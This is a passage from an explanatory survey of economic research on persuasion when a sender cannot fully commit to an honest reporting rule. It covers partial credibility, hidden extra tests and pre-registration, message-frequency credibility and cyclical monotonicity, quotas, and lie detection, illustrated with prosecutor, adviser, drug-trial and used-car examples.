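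Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, such a drop occurs at some prior and some value of x whenever a sender with state-independent preferences benefits from commitment. The drop rarely occurs at x = 1, though. The full-commitment payoff survives a small loss of credibility at every prior exactly when, for each state, the sender can get his best outcome at some belief that leaves that state possible. The judge example meets this condition because the judge convicts while still thinking the defendant may be innocent. The last example doesn't, because the firm has to rule out a bad economy. Almost all preferences meet the condition, so the full-commitment model is usually a good approximation for a sender who very rarely overrides.

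The drops also depend on x being fixed. In the 2019 version, a sender who can buy credibility never loses much from a tiny rise in its cost, because he can adjust how much he buys.

### The adviser gains from any credibility

The prosecutor gains nothing from an x of 0.5, but the adviser with a fixed bias does. Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, studies the adviser's case with a uniform θ and quadratic losses. Min shows that, however large the bias is, the sender and receiver can both be strictly better off under partial commitment than in cheap talk, and better off still under full commitment. Min's thesis, *Essays on Information Design and Regulation* (2017), motivates the model with researchers who may be tempted to manipulate how they report experimental data.

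Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.12, x is 0.5, and he announces that he will say whether θ is above or below one half. When he overrides, he says "above" if θ is more than 0.34. The receiver allows for this and chooses 0.22 after "below" and 0.70 after "above". Her expected loss is 0.0255, compared with 0.0352 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, and the adviser's loss falls by the same amount. If his bias is 0.3, cheap talk conveys nothing and her loss is 0.0833, but the same announcement with the same x reduces it to 0.0462.

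Min finds that truthful rules can improve on cheap talk, and so can rules that produce pure noise. For example, suppose the bias is 0.3, x is 0.3, and the announced rule says "low" whatever θ is. An adviser who overrides it says "low" if θ is below 0.185 and "high" otherwise. The receiver knows that most "low" messages come from the rule and reveal nothing, so she chooses 0.38 after "low" and 0.59 after "high". An adviser with θ = 0 wants 0.3, so he prefers to say "low". In ordinary cheap talk, "low" would lead to an action too low for any adviser to want. The receiver's loss falls from 0.0833 under cheap talk to 0.0720.

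### When the sender also has proof

Fréchette and colleagues add verifiable claims to the override model. In their theory, more commitment leads the sender to reveal more information when claims cannot be verified and less when they can.

Suppose the prosecutor always has proof of guilt or innocence and can either show it or stay silent. With full commitment, he would stay silent about every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and prove the innocence of the rest. The judge would convict after silence, so the prosecutor would win 60 percent of cases, the same share as if he had no proof to show.

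When he overrides the rule, he proves guilt if he can and otherwise stays silent. Silence is then weaker evidence of guilt, because he no longer stays silent about the guilty defendants in these cases. The judge convicts after silence only if he stays silent about at least as many guilty defendants as innocent ones. Even if the rule has him prove the innocence of every innocent defendant, this requires 0.3x ≥ 0.7(1 − x), or x ≥ 0.7. If x is lower, she acquits after silence, and his best rule is to prove guilt whenever he can.

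| Credibility x | Convictions without proof | Just verdicts without proof | Convictions with proof | Just verdicts with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The figures with proof depend on how the prosecutor breaks ties. Once silence is enough to win, a prosecutor who overrides in a guilty case does equally well by showing proof or saying nothing. Fréchette and colleagues assume that an indifferent sender tells the truth when the true state is the one he wants the receiver to believe. If the prosecutor stayed silent instead, he would need an x of only 4/7 and would again win 60 percent of cases.

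### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions with 384 students at New York University. The students played the ball game with one red ball and two blue balls in the urn. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 if she guessed the colour correctly. The sender set his rule with sliders, one for each colour, and could secretly revise it later. He could always send an empty message, and in half of the treatments he could not name the wrong colour.

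Each rule about lying had three treatments, with x equal to 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Every student played 25 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each time, and saw the full results after every round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means she would always guess correctly, and 0 means the messages would not help her.

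| Treatment | Predicted, x = 0.2 | Observed | Predicted, x = 0.8 | Observed | Predicted, x = 1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims unverifiable | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Claims verifiable | 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the averages in the predicted directions. At x = 0.8, senders also changed their rules as predicted after learning the colour. When they could lie, the correlation fell from 0.43 for their announced rules to 0.02 for their revisions. When they could not lie, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers relied on the announced rule much more when x was 1 than when it was 0.2.

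But the sizes of the effects did not match the theory. With full commitment, the theory predicts the same correlation whether or not senders can lie, but the observed correlation was 0.77 when they could not lie and 0.34 when they could. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which a sender announces the rule he would follow if he had no commitment. If he can lie, he always says "red", so the receiver learns nothing. If he cannot, he discloses a red ball and sends an empty message for a blue one, so she can always infer the color.

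They could identify these senders at x = 0.8 by comparing each sender's announced rule with his revision. When claims were unverifiable, about 30 percent of strategies fitted the pattern and 46 percent were close to the equilibrium. When claims were verifiable, the shares were 33 percent and 23 percent. A statistical model that allowed for these differences between senders, and for random mistakes by both sides, reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap at full commitment.

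Receivers' mistakes explain less of the gap. Receivers were not perfectly Bayesian, but if senders had responded optimally to their actual behaviour, the correlations would have been 0.75 and 0.60, which accounts for about a third of the gap. A dislike of lying doesn't explain the gap, because it would make senders more informative when they could lie, and they were less informative than predicted.

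The experiment doesn't show why some senders ignore their power to commit. They may not understand what the first stage does, or they may have wrong beliefs about how receivers will respond. Choosing a whole rule in advance is also harder than choosing one message after seeing the ball, and senders may commit to the same messages they would choose later.

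## What if the sender can run extra tests and show only some results?

A prosecutor who overrides his announced rule gives the judge a false report. If he has a private laboratory, he can also mislead her with genuine results. He announces a test and reports its result honestly, then runs three more in private and shows her only the results that point to guilt. She does not know how many results he left out.

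Dai and colleagues built their model with drug companies in mind. Companies register some trials in advance and must report them, but they can run further trials after approval without registering them first. The law requires companies to report these results too. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials that legally had to be reported were reported within the one-year limit.

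In the model, the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. He publicly chooses a first test, and both sides see the result. He then privately learns his capacity, the number of further tests he can run. He runs as many of these as he likes, one at a time, and shows the receiver any selection of the results. She knows only how likely each capacity is. A test can have any design, from one that reveals the state to one that reveals nothing. The commitment payoff is what he would earn if he could promise to run no further tests.

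The prosecutor does just as well without being able to make this promise. His best first test leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either 0.5 or 0. At 0.5 she convicts, so stronger evidence would gain him nothing. At 0 she knows that the defendant is innocent, and no genuine result can change her mind. He can therefore win 60 percent of cases whatever she thinks his capacity is, whereas he would have lost every case with an override probability of one half. The adviser also loses nothing, because his first test can reveal θ, which leaves him no results worth hiding.

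### A sender who would like to prove more

In the main example in Dai and colleagues' paper, the sender does lose. The state is good or bad, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the receiver's action. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. These choices are best for her if, for example, action 2 earns her 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and action 3 earns her 3 and −3.

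Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are good. With full commitment, the sender uses a test that passes all 200 good cases and 400 bad ones. After a pass, the receiver believes the case is good with probability 1/3 and chooses 2. The sender earns 1.2 on average, compared with 0.6 if he revealed the state.

Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would earn more by proving some state that the belief leaves possible. A belief of 1/3 is non-credible because it earns him 2, while proving the good state would earn him 3. In this example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible.

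Now suppose the sender has one extra test in half of all cases. After a pass, he can use it to learn the state, show the result if the state is good, and otherwise keep quiet. If the receiver did not allow for this, the sender would get 3 in good cases and still get 2 in bad ones. But he would reveal 100 of the 200 good cases, leaving 100 good cases among the 500 passes with no further result. Her belief that the state is good would fall to 0.2 after silence and she would choose 0, so the commitment outcome cannot be an equilibrium.

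In his best equilibrium, the first test is stricter and passes only 250 bad cases along with the 200 good ones. He has an extra test in 225 of these 450 cases, of which 100 are good and 125 are bad. He uses one that passes all 100 good cases and 50 of the bad ones, and he shows only the passes. The receiver's belief is 2/3 in those 150 cases, and she chooses 3. The other 300 cases that passed the first test include 100 good ones, so her belief is 1/3 and she chooses 2. He earns 1.05 on average.

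| Chance that the sender has an extra test | Sender's best equilibrium payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 1.17 | 0.03 |
| 50 percent | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 90 percent | 1.14 | 0 |
| 100 percent | 1.20 | 0 |

### Why uncertainty about the number of tests matters

The sender loses nothing if the receiver knows whether he can run an extra test. If she knows he can run exactly one, he runs a test that reveals nothing and shows her the result, which proves that he has no other result to hide. The same approach works for any known number of extra tests, and Dai and colleagues prove that the sender then earns his commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

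The trick fails when the receiver does not know whether the sender has an extra test, because a sender without one cannot prove it. When the chance of an extra test is 90 percent, for example, the sender's best equilibrium uses the commitment test. If he has an extra test, he shows a result that reveals nothing, and the receiver chooses 2. If he has none, she is suspicious of his silence and chooses 2 only half the time. His payoff is lowest, at 1.0, when the chance of an extra test is two thirds.

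Dai and colleagues prove that the sender falls short of his commitment payoff in every equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- In some state, he would rather prove that state than accept any belief that his best rule produces there.
- The receiver thinks that sufficiently many different capacities are each reasonably likely.

The example meets the first condition whenever the good state has a probability below 1/3. The proof compares senders with different capacities. If the sender came close to 1.2 on average, the receiver's belief would be near 1/3 in most good cases, whatever the sender's capacity. A sender could then copy the strategy of a sender with one fewer test and use his last test to prove the good state. This would raise his payoff from 2 to 3 in the 20 percent of cases that are good, so each additional test would add about 0.2 to his average payoff. But no payoff can exceed 3,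 so the average payoff cannot keep rising this way over many capacities.

If only a few capacities are possible, the sender may avoid the loss. Dai and colleagues give an example with actions 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, where the receiver moves up an action when the belief that the case is good reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Of 1,200 cases, 450 are good. The sender has one test in 800 of the 1,200 cases, of which 300 are good and 500 are bad. He uses a test that passes all 300 good cases and 300 of the bad ones, and he shows only the passes. The receiver's belief is 1/2 after a pass. After silence it is 1/4, because the 200 hidden failures mix with the 400 cases in which he had no test. These are the beliefs he would choose under full commitment. He can produce them only by hiding the failures, which the receiver can't tell apart from the cases without a test.

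The sender also does nearly as well in some equilibrium as he would with commitment if one capacity is almost certain. But if the receiver cannot put an upper limit on his capacity, there is another equilibrium in which she is so suspicious that he reveals the state in his first test. Dai and colleagues find that small costs of testing or disclosure do not remove either kind of equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that their results also hold if he learns his capacity before choosing the first test, as long as his payoff is averaged over capacities.

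### When every test is private

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) remove the public first test, so the receiver sees only what the sender chooses to show. They find that the sender can still often earn his full-commitment payoff.

Suppose the prosecutor can run a test either once or twice, with equal probability. He designs a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 32 percent of innocent ones. He runs it as often as he can and shows one "guilty" result if he has any. Of the 700 innocent defendants, he tests 350 once and gets 112 "guilty" results. He tests the other 350 twice and gets at least one "guilty" result for 188 of them. Together with the 300 guilty defendants, that makes 600 convictions, the same as under full commitment. If the judge assumed he had run the test only once, she would put the probability of guilt at 0.57 after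 seeing a "guilty" result. She knows he may have run it twice, so she puts it at 0.5. He therefore needs a more accurate test than he would use under full commitment, to make up for the possible second attempt.

Arieli and Stewart prove that some equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and the receiver has a punishing action. A punishing action is best for her at some belief, and the sender likes it no better in any state than the actions he obtains under commitment. She takes it whenever he shows her something unexpected. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, such an action always exists, because the worst action for him that his commitment rule produces is one. But if a sender wants the receiver to adopt a product only when it is bad, neither adopting nor rejecting it punishes him in both states. Arieli and Stewart construct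 a case like this in which no equilibrium gives him his commitment payoff.

The prosecutor does worse if he isn't guaranteed a test. If he has no test in 5 percent of cases, the judge acquits in all of them, including those where the defendant is guilty, so the prosecutor can win at most 57 percent of cases. Arieli and Stewart show that a sender with state-independent preferences keeps his commitment payoff only if, in every state, the chance of having no test is no higher than the chance that his commitment rule leads to the action he likes least. The judge never acquits a guilty defendant under the prosecutor's rule, so the limit is zero when the defendant is guilty.

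### Whether the two papers conflict

For the sender who earns 0, 2 or 3, the two papers seem to give opposite answers. He earns 1.2 under Arieli and Stewart's theorem, whatever the distribution of capacities, but 1.05 under Dai and colleagues' analysis when he has an extra test half the time. The difference comes from what the receiver is allowed to believe after an unexpected result.

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which leaves her beliefs unrestricted in that situation. Even if the sender shows her conclusive proof that the state is good, she can believe that it is bad and choose 0. This threat stops him from looking for proof. Dai and colleagues use a stricter concept, under which she cannot believe in a state that the evidence rules out. She must then choose 3 when he shows her proof of the good state, so the threat disappears.

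Arieli and Stewart also consider a restriction of this kind, under which their result requires a punishing action for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. They show that when preferences are state-independent, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement that the commitment rule produce only credible beliefs. So in both papers, the prosecutor keeps his payoff under the stricter concept, but the sender in the example has no such guarantee.

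So the papers do not contradict each other, and the stricter concept seems more convincing, since it is hard to see why a receiver would act against conclusive proof. But Arieli and Stewart point out that the two concepts would coincide if such proof were impossible, that is, if no test could completely rule out a state. They also defend suspicion of unexpected evidence more generally, because a receiver who sees it might infer that the sender could run many tests and has hidden the other results.

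Their condition also holds for some senders whose preferences depend on the state. Suppose a buyer values a product at 2 with probability 2/3 and at 1 otherwise. A monopolist who knows only this charges 2 and earns 4/3. A buyer who could commit would pool all the low values with half the high ones. The monopolist would be willing to charge that group 1, which gives the buyer 1/3 on average and leaves the monopolist's profit at 4/3. The buyer can achieve this without commitment by privately gathering evidence about the value and showing part of it. If the monopolist sees anything unexpected, it charges the highest value the evidence allows.

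### Choosing not to find out

In both of these models, the sender can prove the result of each test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who learns in private and can prove something about his final belief, but nothing about how he reached it. There are two states, and a higher belief by the receiver never makes the sender worse off.

Suppose an independent body will certify that the probability of a defendant's guilt is at least 0.75 if the prosecutor's findings support this. The prosecutor can also stay silent. If the judge took a certificate to mean 0.9, he could investigate less thoroughly, stop at 0.8, and obtain certificates more often. She would not notice, because she does not see how he investigates. This temptation disappears only if she takes a certificate to mean 0.75, the lowest probability it allows. He therefore investigates so that the probability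 of guilt ends up at either 0.75 or 0, and he wins 40 percent of cases.

| Certificate requires a probability of at least | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Escudé proves that the receiver learns everything the sender has learned whenever the sender can prove news good enough to raise his payoff. The sender can then influence the receiver only by choosing what not to find out. With a threshold of 0.5, half of the defendants with certificates are innocent, and the prosecutor doesn't know which ones. The judge does best if she accepts only conclusive proof of guilt, because the prosecutor then has to learn the truth to win any case.

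Being able to prove more can hurt the sender. Suppose the prior is 0.5, and he earns 2 if the receiver's belief is between 0.4 and 0.8, 3 if it is higher and 0 if it is lower. If he can prove nothing, he learns nothing and earns 2. If he can prove a belief of 0.9 or more, the receiver takes silence to mean that he looked for this proof and failed, and his average earnings fall to 5/3. He would rather promise not to look, but she could not check that he kept the promise.

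In Escudé's model, a sender earns his full commitment payoff if he can prove his exact belief, or prove that his belief is at least as high as its actual level. The sender in the first example would again earn 1.2. An unfavourable later test lowers the belief he can prove, whereas in Dai and colleagues' model he can still show an old favourable result after such a test.

### What pre-registration would change

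Pre-registration puts the design of every test on a public record before the sender runs it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result on public tests with verifiable results then applies, and the sender can do as well as it could with full commitment.

With a registry, the sender in Dai and colleagues' example would run the commitment test and register no others. The lack of other entries would show that he was hiding no results, and he would earn 1.2 whatever his capacity to run extra tests. The receiver would lose the 0.15 that she gains when he has an extra private test half the time, so the registry benefits the sender at her expense. The registry has to cover later tests as well, since the first test is already public in this model.

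A registry can help even if senders break the reporting rules, because the receiver can see that a result is missing and treat that as bad news. But if most companies report late whatever they find, as the 41 percent figure suggests, a missing result is only weak evidence of a bad one.

In Arieli and Stewart's model, registration would not raise the prosecutor's best payoff, which is already 60 percent. It would let him use the simpler test that wrongly reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge could take the result at face value. The outcome would no longer depend on how the receiver reacts to unexpected evidence, so registration would also help senders whose receivers have no punishing action. It would not help a prosecutor who sometimes has no test to run.

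Registration changes the outcome most in Escudé's model, because the model assumes that the sender cannot prove how he learned. In Escudé's main example, the prior is 0.25, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver's belief is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or higher. He can prove only that his own belief is at least 0.5. Without registration, he stops at 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average. If he could register a test that leads to a belief of either 0 or 0.8, he would earn 0.94 on average, and the receiver would also be better informed. But a registry that also published every result would hurt the judge who accepts only conclusive proof. The prosecutor could return to his commitment test and win 60 percent of cases, and the share of just verdicts would fall from 100 percent to 70 percent.

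## What if people can check only how often each message is sent?

A public registry lets outsiders see the design of every test, but often they see only totals. For example, many universities publish how many students received each grade, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular student deserved an A. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study a sender whose receiver knows the announced reporting rule and the overall frequency of each message, but not which states produced which messages.

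The sender can secretly swap messages between states as long as he doesn't change how often he sends each message, which the receiver would notice. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the receiver's response to each message is best for her when he follows the rule, and no such swap would benefit him given those responses. A rule that reveals nothing is always credible, because she does the same thing after every message.

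### Why the prosecutor can keep his promise

Under full commitment, the prosecutor reports 600 of 1,000 defendants as guilty. If the judge can count the reports, the prosecutor cannot report all 1,000 as guilty. He can still swap two reports, calling a guilty defendant innocent and an additional innocent one guilty, but the judge convicts 600 people either way. Because he gains nothing by swapping, his reporting rule is credible, and he wins 60 percent of cases, compared with none in cheap talk.

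The same holds for any sender with state-independent preferences, because his payoff depends only on how often the receiver takes each action, and swaps don't change that. Lin and Liu conclude that such a sender can persuade as if he had full commitment, just by publishing his message frequencies and sticking to them. To earn its full-commitment payoff of 5/3 instead of 1, the think tank from the earlier example needs to name reform 1 in a third of cases.

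But the prosecutor has no reason to prefer his rule, because he would do equally well by reporting 600 innocent defendants as guilty, in which case only 10 percent of verdicts would be just. If he slightly preferred convicting the innocent, perhaps because they appeal less often, he would gain by reporting innocent defendants as guilty in place of guilty ones, and he would abandon the rule. If he slightly preferred convicting the guilty, he would strictly prefer to follow it.

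### Cyclical monotonicity

To see whether a swap pays, we can compare two sums. Suppose a rule leads to action a in state θ and to action a′ in state θ′, and let u be the sender's payoff. Exchanging the messages in one case of each kind does not pay if

u(θ, a) + u(θ′, a′) ≥ u(θ, a′) + u(θ′, a).

Lin and Liu illustrate this with a school that gains 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when the employer hires a weak one. With the same students and employers as in the earlier grading example, its best rule again gives the top grade to all 300 strong students and 300 of the 700 weak ones. This rule is credible because swapping the grades of a strong student with the top grade and a weak student without it would leave the school with a gain of 1 from the pair instead of 2.

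With more states and actions, a sender may gain by rearranging several messages even when he can't gain by exchanging two. Suppose there are three kinds of patients and three drugs, A, B and C, one right for each kind. Compared with prescribing the right drug, a doctor gains 2 whenever he gives B to a patient who needs A, C to one who needs B, or A to one who needs C. He loses 3 from each of the other three mistakes. Exchanging the drugs of two patients of different kinds loses him 1, since he gains 2 on one and loses 3 on the other. But if he makes all three profitable mistakes together, on one patient of each kind, he gains 6 and still prescribes each drug as often as before.

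The general condition covers circles of any length. In a circle, each state in a list of state-action pairs that the rule produces takes the action of the next pair, and the last state takes the first action. The rule is cyclically monotone if no circle raises the sender's total payoff. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when it is cyclically monotone. This is because any reassignment that keeps the total number of each message the same only permutes the messages among the cases, and every permutation breaks up into separate circles. If the reassignment raises the sender's total payoff, at least one of those circles must raise it too.

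### Why a fixed total works like a price

When the number of times each message is sent is fixed, using a message in one case means giving it up in another. Lin and Liu connect their condition to Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 result that cyclical monotonicity determines which choices a principal can induce by charging for them. A rule is credible if the messages could be priced so that the sender would choose to follow the rule in every state.

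The right price for the school is 1 per top grade. A strong student's job is worth 2 to the school, so it pays for the grade. A weak student's job is worth 1, so the school is indifferent and is willing to give the grade to only some weak students.

A penalty of 0.24 per unit of action exactly offsets the adviser's bias of 0.12, so he reveals everything. If he swaps his reports for θ = 0.40 and θ = 0.52, he gets his ideal action, 0.52, in the first case, but in the second he gets 0.40 when he wants 0.64. His total loss rises from 0.0288 to 0.0576. In cheap talk, he could have exaggerated in the first case and still reported truthfully in the second.

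### Used cars

Lin and Liu also give an example in which no price works. A seller has 1,000 cars, of which 300 are good. Buyers pay a fixed price and buy a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Selling any car is worth 2 to the seller, while keeping a good one is worth 1 and keeping a bad one is worth nothing.

If he could commit, he would pass all 300 good cars and 300 bad ones, sell 600 and earn 1,200. But he can get 1,500, counting the good cars he keeps, by failing the good cars and passing 600 bad ones. Buyers still see 600 passes. No single cost per pass would make him both pass good cars and fail bad ones, because the cost would have to be at most 1 for the first and at least 2 for the second.

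No other rule that sells cars would be credible. If buyers buy after some message, at least half of the cars with that message are good. Only 30 percent of all cars are good, so there must be another message after which buyers don't buy. The seller can then swap a good car with the first message for a bad car with the second, without changing how often he sends each message. He earns 1 from keeping the good car and 2 from selling the bad one, instead of 2 from selling the good car and 0 from keeping the bad one. Buyers foresee this, so he sells nothing and earns 300.

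This result doesn't depend on the fixed price. Suppose half of the cars are good. A bad car is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to buyers, and a good one is worth $8,000 to the seller and $10,000 to buyers. Two buyers bid for each car, and the seller accepts the higher bid if it is at least what the car is worth to him.

Without information, buyers value the average car at $6,500, but the seller would not sell a good car at that price. Buyers realise they would get only bad cars, so they bid $3,000. He sells the bad cars and keeps the good ones, for an average of $5,500 per car. If he could commit to labelling every car truthfully, he would sell them all and average $6,500.

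But if buyers see only that he labels half of the cars "good", he gains by swapping the labels. He sells a bad car for $10,000 and keeps a good one worth $8,000 to him, so the pair brings him $18,000 instead of $13,000. A less precise rule would not help. Buyers bid $8,000 or more only if at least 5/7 of the cars with a given label are good, so many bad cars must carry other labels and sell for $3,000. Swapping the labels of one of these and a good car with the better label always gains him $5,000. So no credible rule lets him sell good cars.

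Lin and Liu prove a general version of this for the market for lemons, George Akerlof's model of trade in which only sellers know the quality of their goods. No credible rule earns the seller more than he could earn without disclosure. They suggest this is why schools can rely on their own grades while car dealers need warranties or outside certification.

### When frequencies are enough

The school and the car seller differ in how their gain from the receiver's action changes with the state. The school gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, and the employer also prefers strong students. The car seller gains less from selling a good car than a bad one, while the buyer gains more from buying a good one.

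Suppose the states and actions both have a natural order. If a higher state always makes the higher of two actions more attractive to the sender, his payoff is supermodular. If it always makes the higher action less attractive, his payoff is submodular. Lin and Liu show that when the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, a rule is credible exactly when higher states never lead to lower actions. They derive two main results:

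- If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular, no credible rule changes what she does. This assumes that no two actions are equally good for her in every state. The result also covers the car seller, since we can reverse the order of the states.
- If both payoffs are supermodular and the receiver has only two actions, some credible rule gives the sender his full-commitment payoff.

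The table gives the sender's payoff per case in the examples with two states, and the adviser's expected loss.

| Sender | Cheap talk | Known frequencies | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Think tank | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| School | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car seller, fixed price | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Adviser (loss) | 0.0496 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

With more than two actions, shared supermodularity may not be enough. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the receiver has four actions, and the sender's expected payoff is 0.8 if he reveals nothing and about 0.84 with commitment. To get the higher payoff, he has to leave the receiver unsure of the state after both of his messages. He can then gain by moving high states to the message that leads to the higher action and low states to the other. No credible rule gives him more than 0.8.

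Persuasion still works if the sender also prefers full revelation to silence, as the adviser does. For almost all priors, it also works if the sender and receiver agree about the extreme cases. For example, a doctor and a patient may both want aggressive treatment for a severe illness and no treatment for a healthy person, but disagree about the cases in between.

### Small samples and wrong priors

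These results assume a very large population whose make-up the receiver knows. With few cases, the number of guilty defendants varies by chance. Suppose the prosecutor has ten defendants and must report exactly six as guilty. Occasionally more than six are guilty, so even if he names the guilty first, the average probability of guilt after a "guilty" report is 0.498 and the judge acquits. So he can make only five "guilty" reports and wins half of his cases. With 100 defendants, he can make 59 and win 59 percent.

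Lin and Liu prove that credible rules in large finite samples come arbitrarily close to any rule that both sides strictly prefer to follow. This result doesn't cover the prosecutor's rule, because he is indifferent between swaps.

A wrong prior can do more damage. If only 200 of the 1,000 defendants are guilty but the judge believes that 300 are, she still sees the 600 "guilty" reports she expects. She convicts all 600, including 400 innocent people, and reaches the just verdict in 60 percent of cases. Acquitting everyone would have been just in 80 percent. If 300 of the 1,000 were guilty, the prosecutor could create the same error by charging another 500 people he knows to be innocent. He would then win 900 convictions, and "guilty" reports would still make up 60 percent of the total.

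### Quotas on messages

Economists have also studied quotas as a way to make people report honestly. In one example from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007), two people choose between options a and b on many issues, and each may prefer either option strongly or mildly. If there were only one issue, both would always claim a strong preference. Jackson and Sonnenschein let each person report each of the four possible preferences on only a quarter of the issues. A person who claims a strong preference on a minor issue then has one fewer strong claim to use on a major one.

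They prove that the share of false claims shrinks to zero as the number of issues grows, if the group's decision rule is efficient. A rule is efficient if no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Unlike Lin and Liu's receiver, the group fixes its decision rule in advance and applies it to whatever people claim.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate in *Quota Mechanisms* how well quotas work when samples are small or the designer has the wrong prior. If a doctor must divide three drugs among 200 patients by quota, at most 10 percent of patients are expected to get the wrong drug. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2 percent get the wrong drug. This share can exceed 1 percent because a patient who misses out on the first drug may get the second, leaving someone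 who needs the second with the third. These guarantees require the intended prescriptions to be cyclically monotone in the doctor's preferences.

Lin and Liu leave open what happens if the receiver sees only the average grade, which is a cruder check than seeing how often each grade is given. In the adviser example, the average is enough. If he has to keep the average action at 0.5, his bias again lowers his expected payoff by a fixed amount, so he does best to tell the truth.

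### Counting messages over time

Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows how a receiver can enforce the frequencies when reports arrive one at a time and the sender never sees her actions. In the prosecutor example, the judge would treat every 1,000 defendants as a block. Once the prosecutor has used his 600 "guilty" reports, she acquits everyone else in the block. If he uses his 400 "innocent" reports first, she convicts the rest, even those he calls innocent. In a long block, an honest prosecutor runs out of either message only near the end, so she rarely has to act against her own judgement. A very patient prosecutor can then get as close as he likes to winning 60 percent of cases.

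This result relies on a judge who tolerates small losses. Jain contrasts it with earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who required the receiver to take her best action after every history. A judge who did this would never convict someone she believed innocent, so the quota would have no effect. Under that requirement, repetition does not help a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state.

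If the states are independent, Jain proves that the receiver can do no better than count messages. If they are correlated, she can also check the order of the messages. In one example, the state has a two-thirds chance of staying the same from one period to the next. The sender reports the state in odd periods and has to repeat his message in the following even period, or the receiver will ignore him from then on. Reversing his reports would raise his average payoff in odd periods from 0.5 to 1, but he would have to repeat each false report, which would lower his average payoff in even periods from 2.67 to 1.83. He therefore reports truthfully, and the receiver earns 2.33 on average, compared with at most 2 if she checked only frequencies.

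## What if false reports are caught only some of the time?

By counting messages, the judge learns how often the prosecutor says "guilty" but not which reports are false. Suppose she instead has an auditor who checks every "guilty" report, exposes a false one with probability p, and never objects to a true one. The prosecutor cannot commit to anything, and he faces no penalty if the auditor catches him.

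He then has no reason to hold back, so he calls all 1,000 defendants guilty. The auditor exposes some of the 700 false reports, and the judge acquits those defendants. The reports that survive cover 300 guilty defendants and 700(1 − p) innocent ones, so she convicts only if

700(1 − p) ≤ 300, which gives p ≥ 4/7.

If p is below 4/7, the judge ignores the reports and acquits everyone. At 4/7, she convicts 300 guilty and 300 innocent defendants, so the prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases, as he would with full commitment. As p rises further, he keeps lying but the auditor catches more of his lies, and the share of defendants convicted, 0.3 + 0.7(1 − p), falls towards 30 percent. The convictions he loses are all of innocent people, so the share of just verdicts rises from 70 to 100 percent.

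The override model had the same threshold, but there the prosecutor kept his 60 percent by using any extra credibility to announce a less honest rule. Here he already lies in every case he can, so the judge gets all the gains from better auditing.

A prosecutor who can commit adjusts to the auditor. If he commits to calling a fraction y of innocent defendants guilty, the false report goes uncaught for a fraction y(1 − p) of innocent defendants. As p rises, he can raise y to keep this fraction at 3/7, so he still wins 60 percent of cases until y reaches 1, at p = 4/7. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find in general that weak lie detection makes a committed sender lie more and leaves both sides' payoffs unchanged.

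When detection is strong, they find that the sender also starts to lie when the truth favors him. Their detector can flag any false report, including an "innocent" report about a guilty defendant. With p = 0.8, the prosecutor does best to call five in nine guilty defendants innocent, and to tell the truth about one in 21 innocent defendants. The judge then convicts after either message unless a flag proves innocence. Because true reports are never flagged, the 33 innocent defendants whom the prosecutor truthfully calls innocent are all convicted, along with the guilty defendants he calls innocent.

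In the table, the auditor checks only "guilty" reports when the prosecutor has no commitment, and all reports when he has full commitment.

| Detection rate p | Convictions, no commitment | Just verdicts, no commitment | Convictions, full commitment | Just verdicts, full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4/7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
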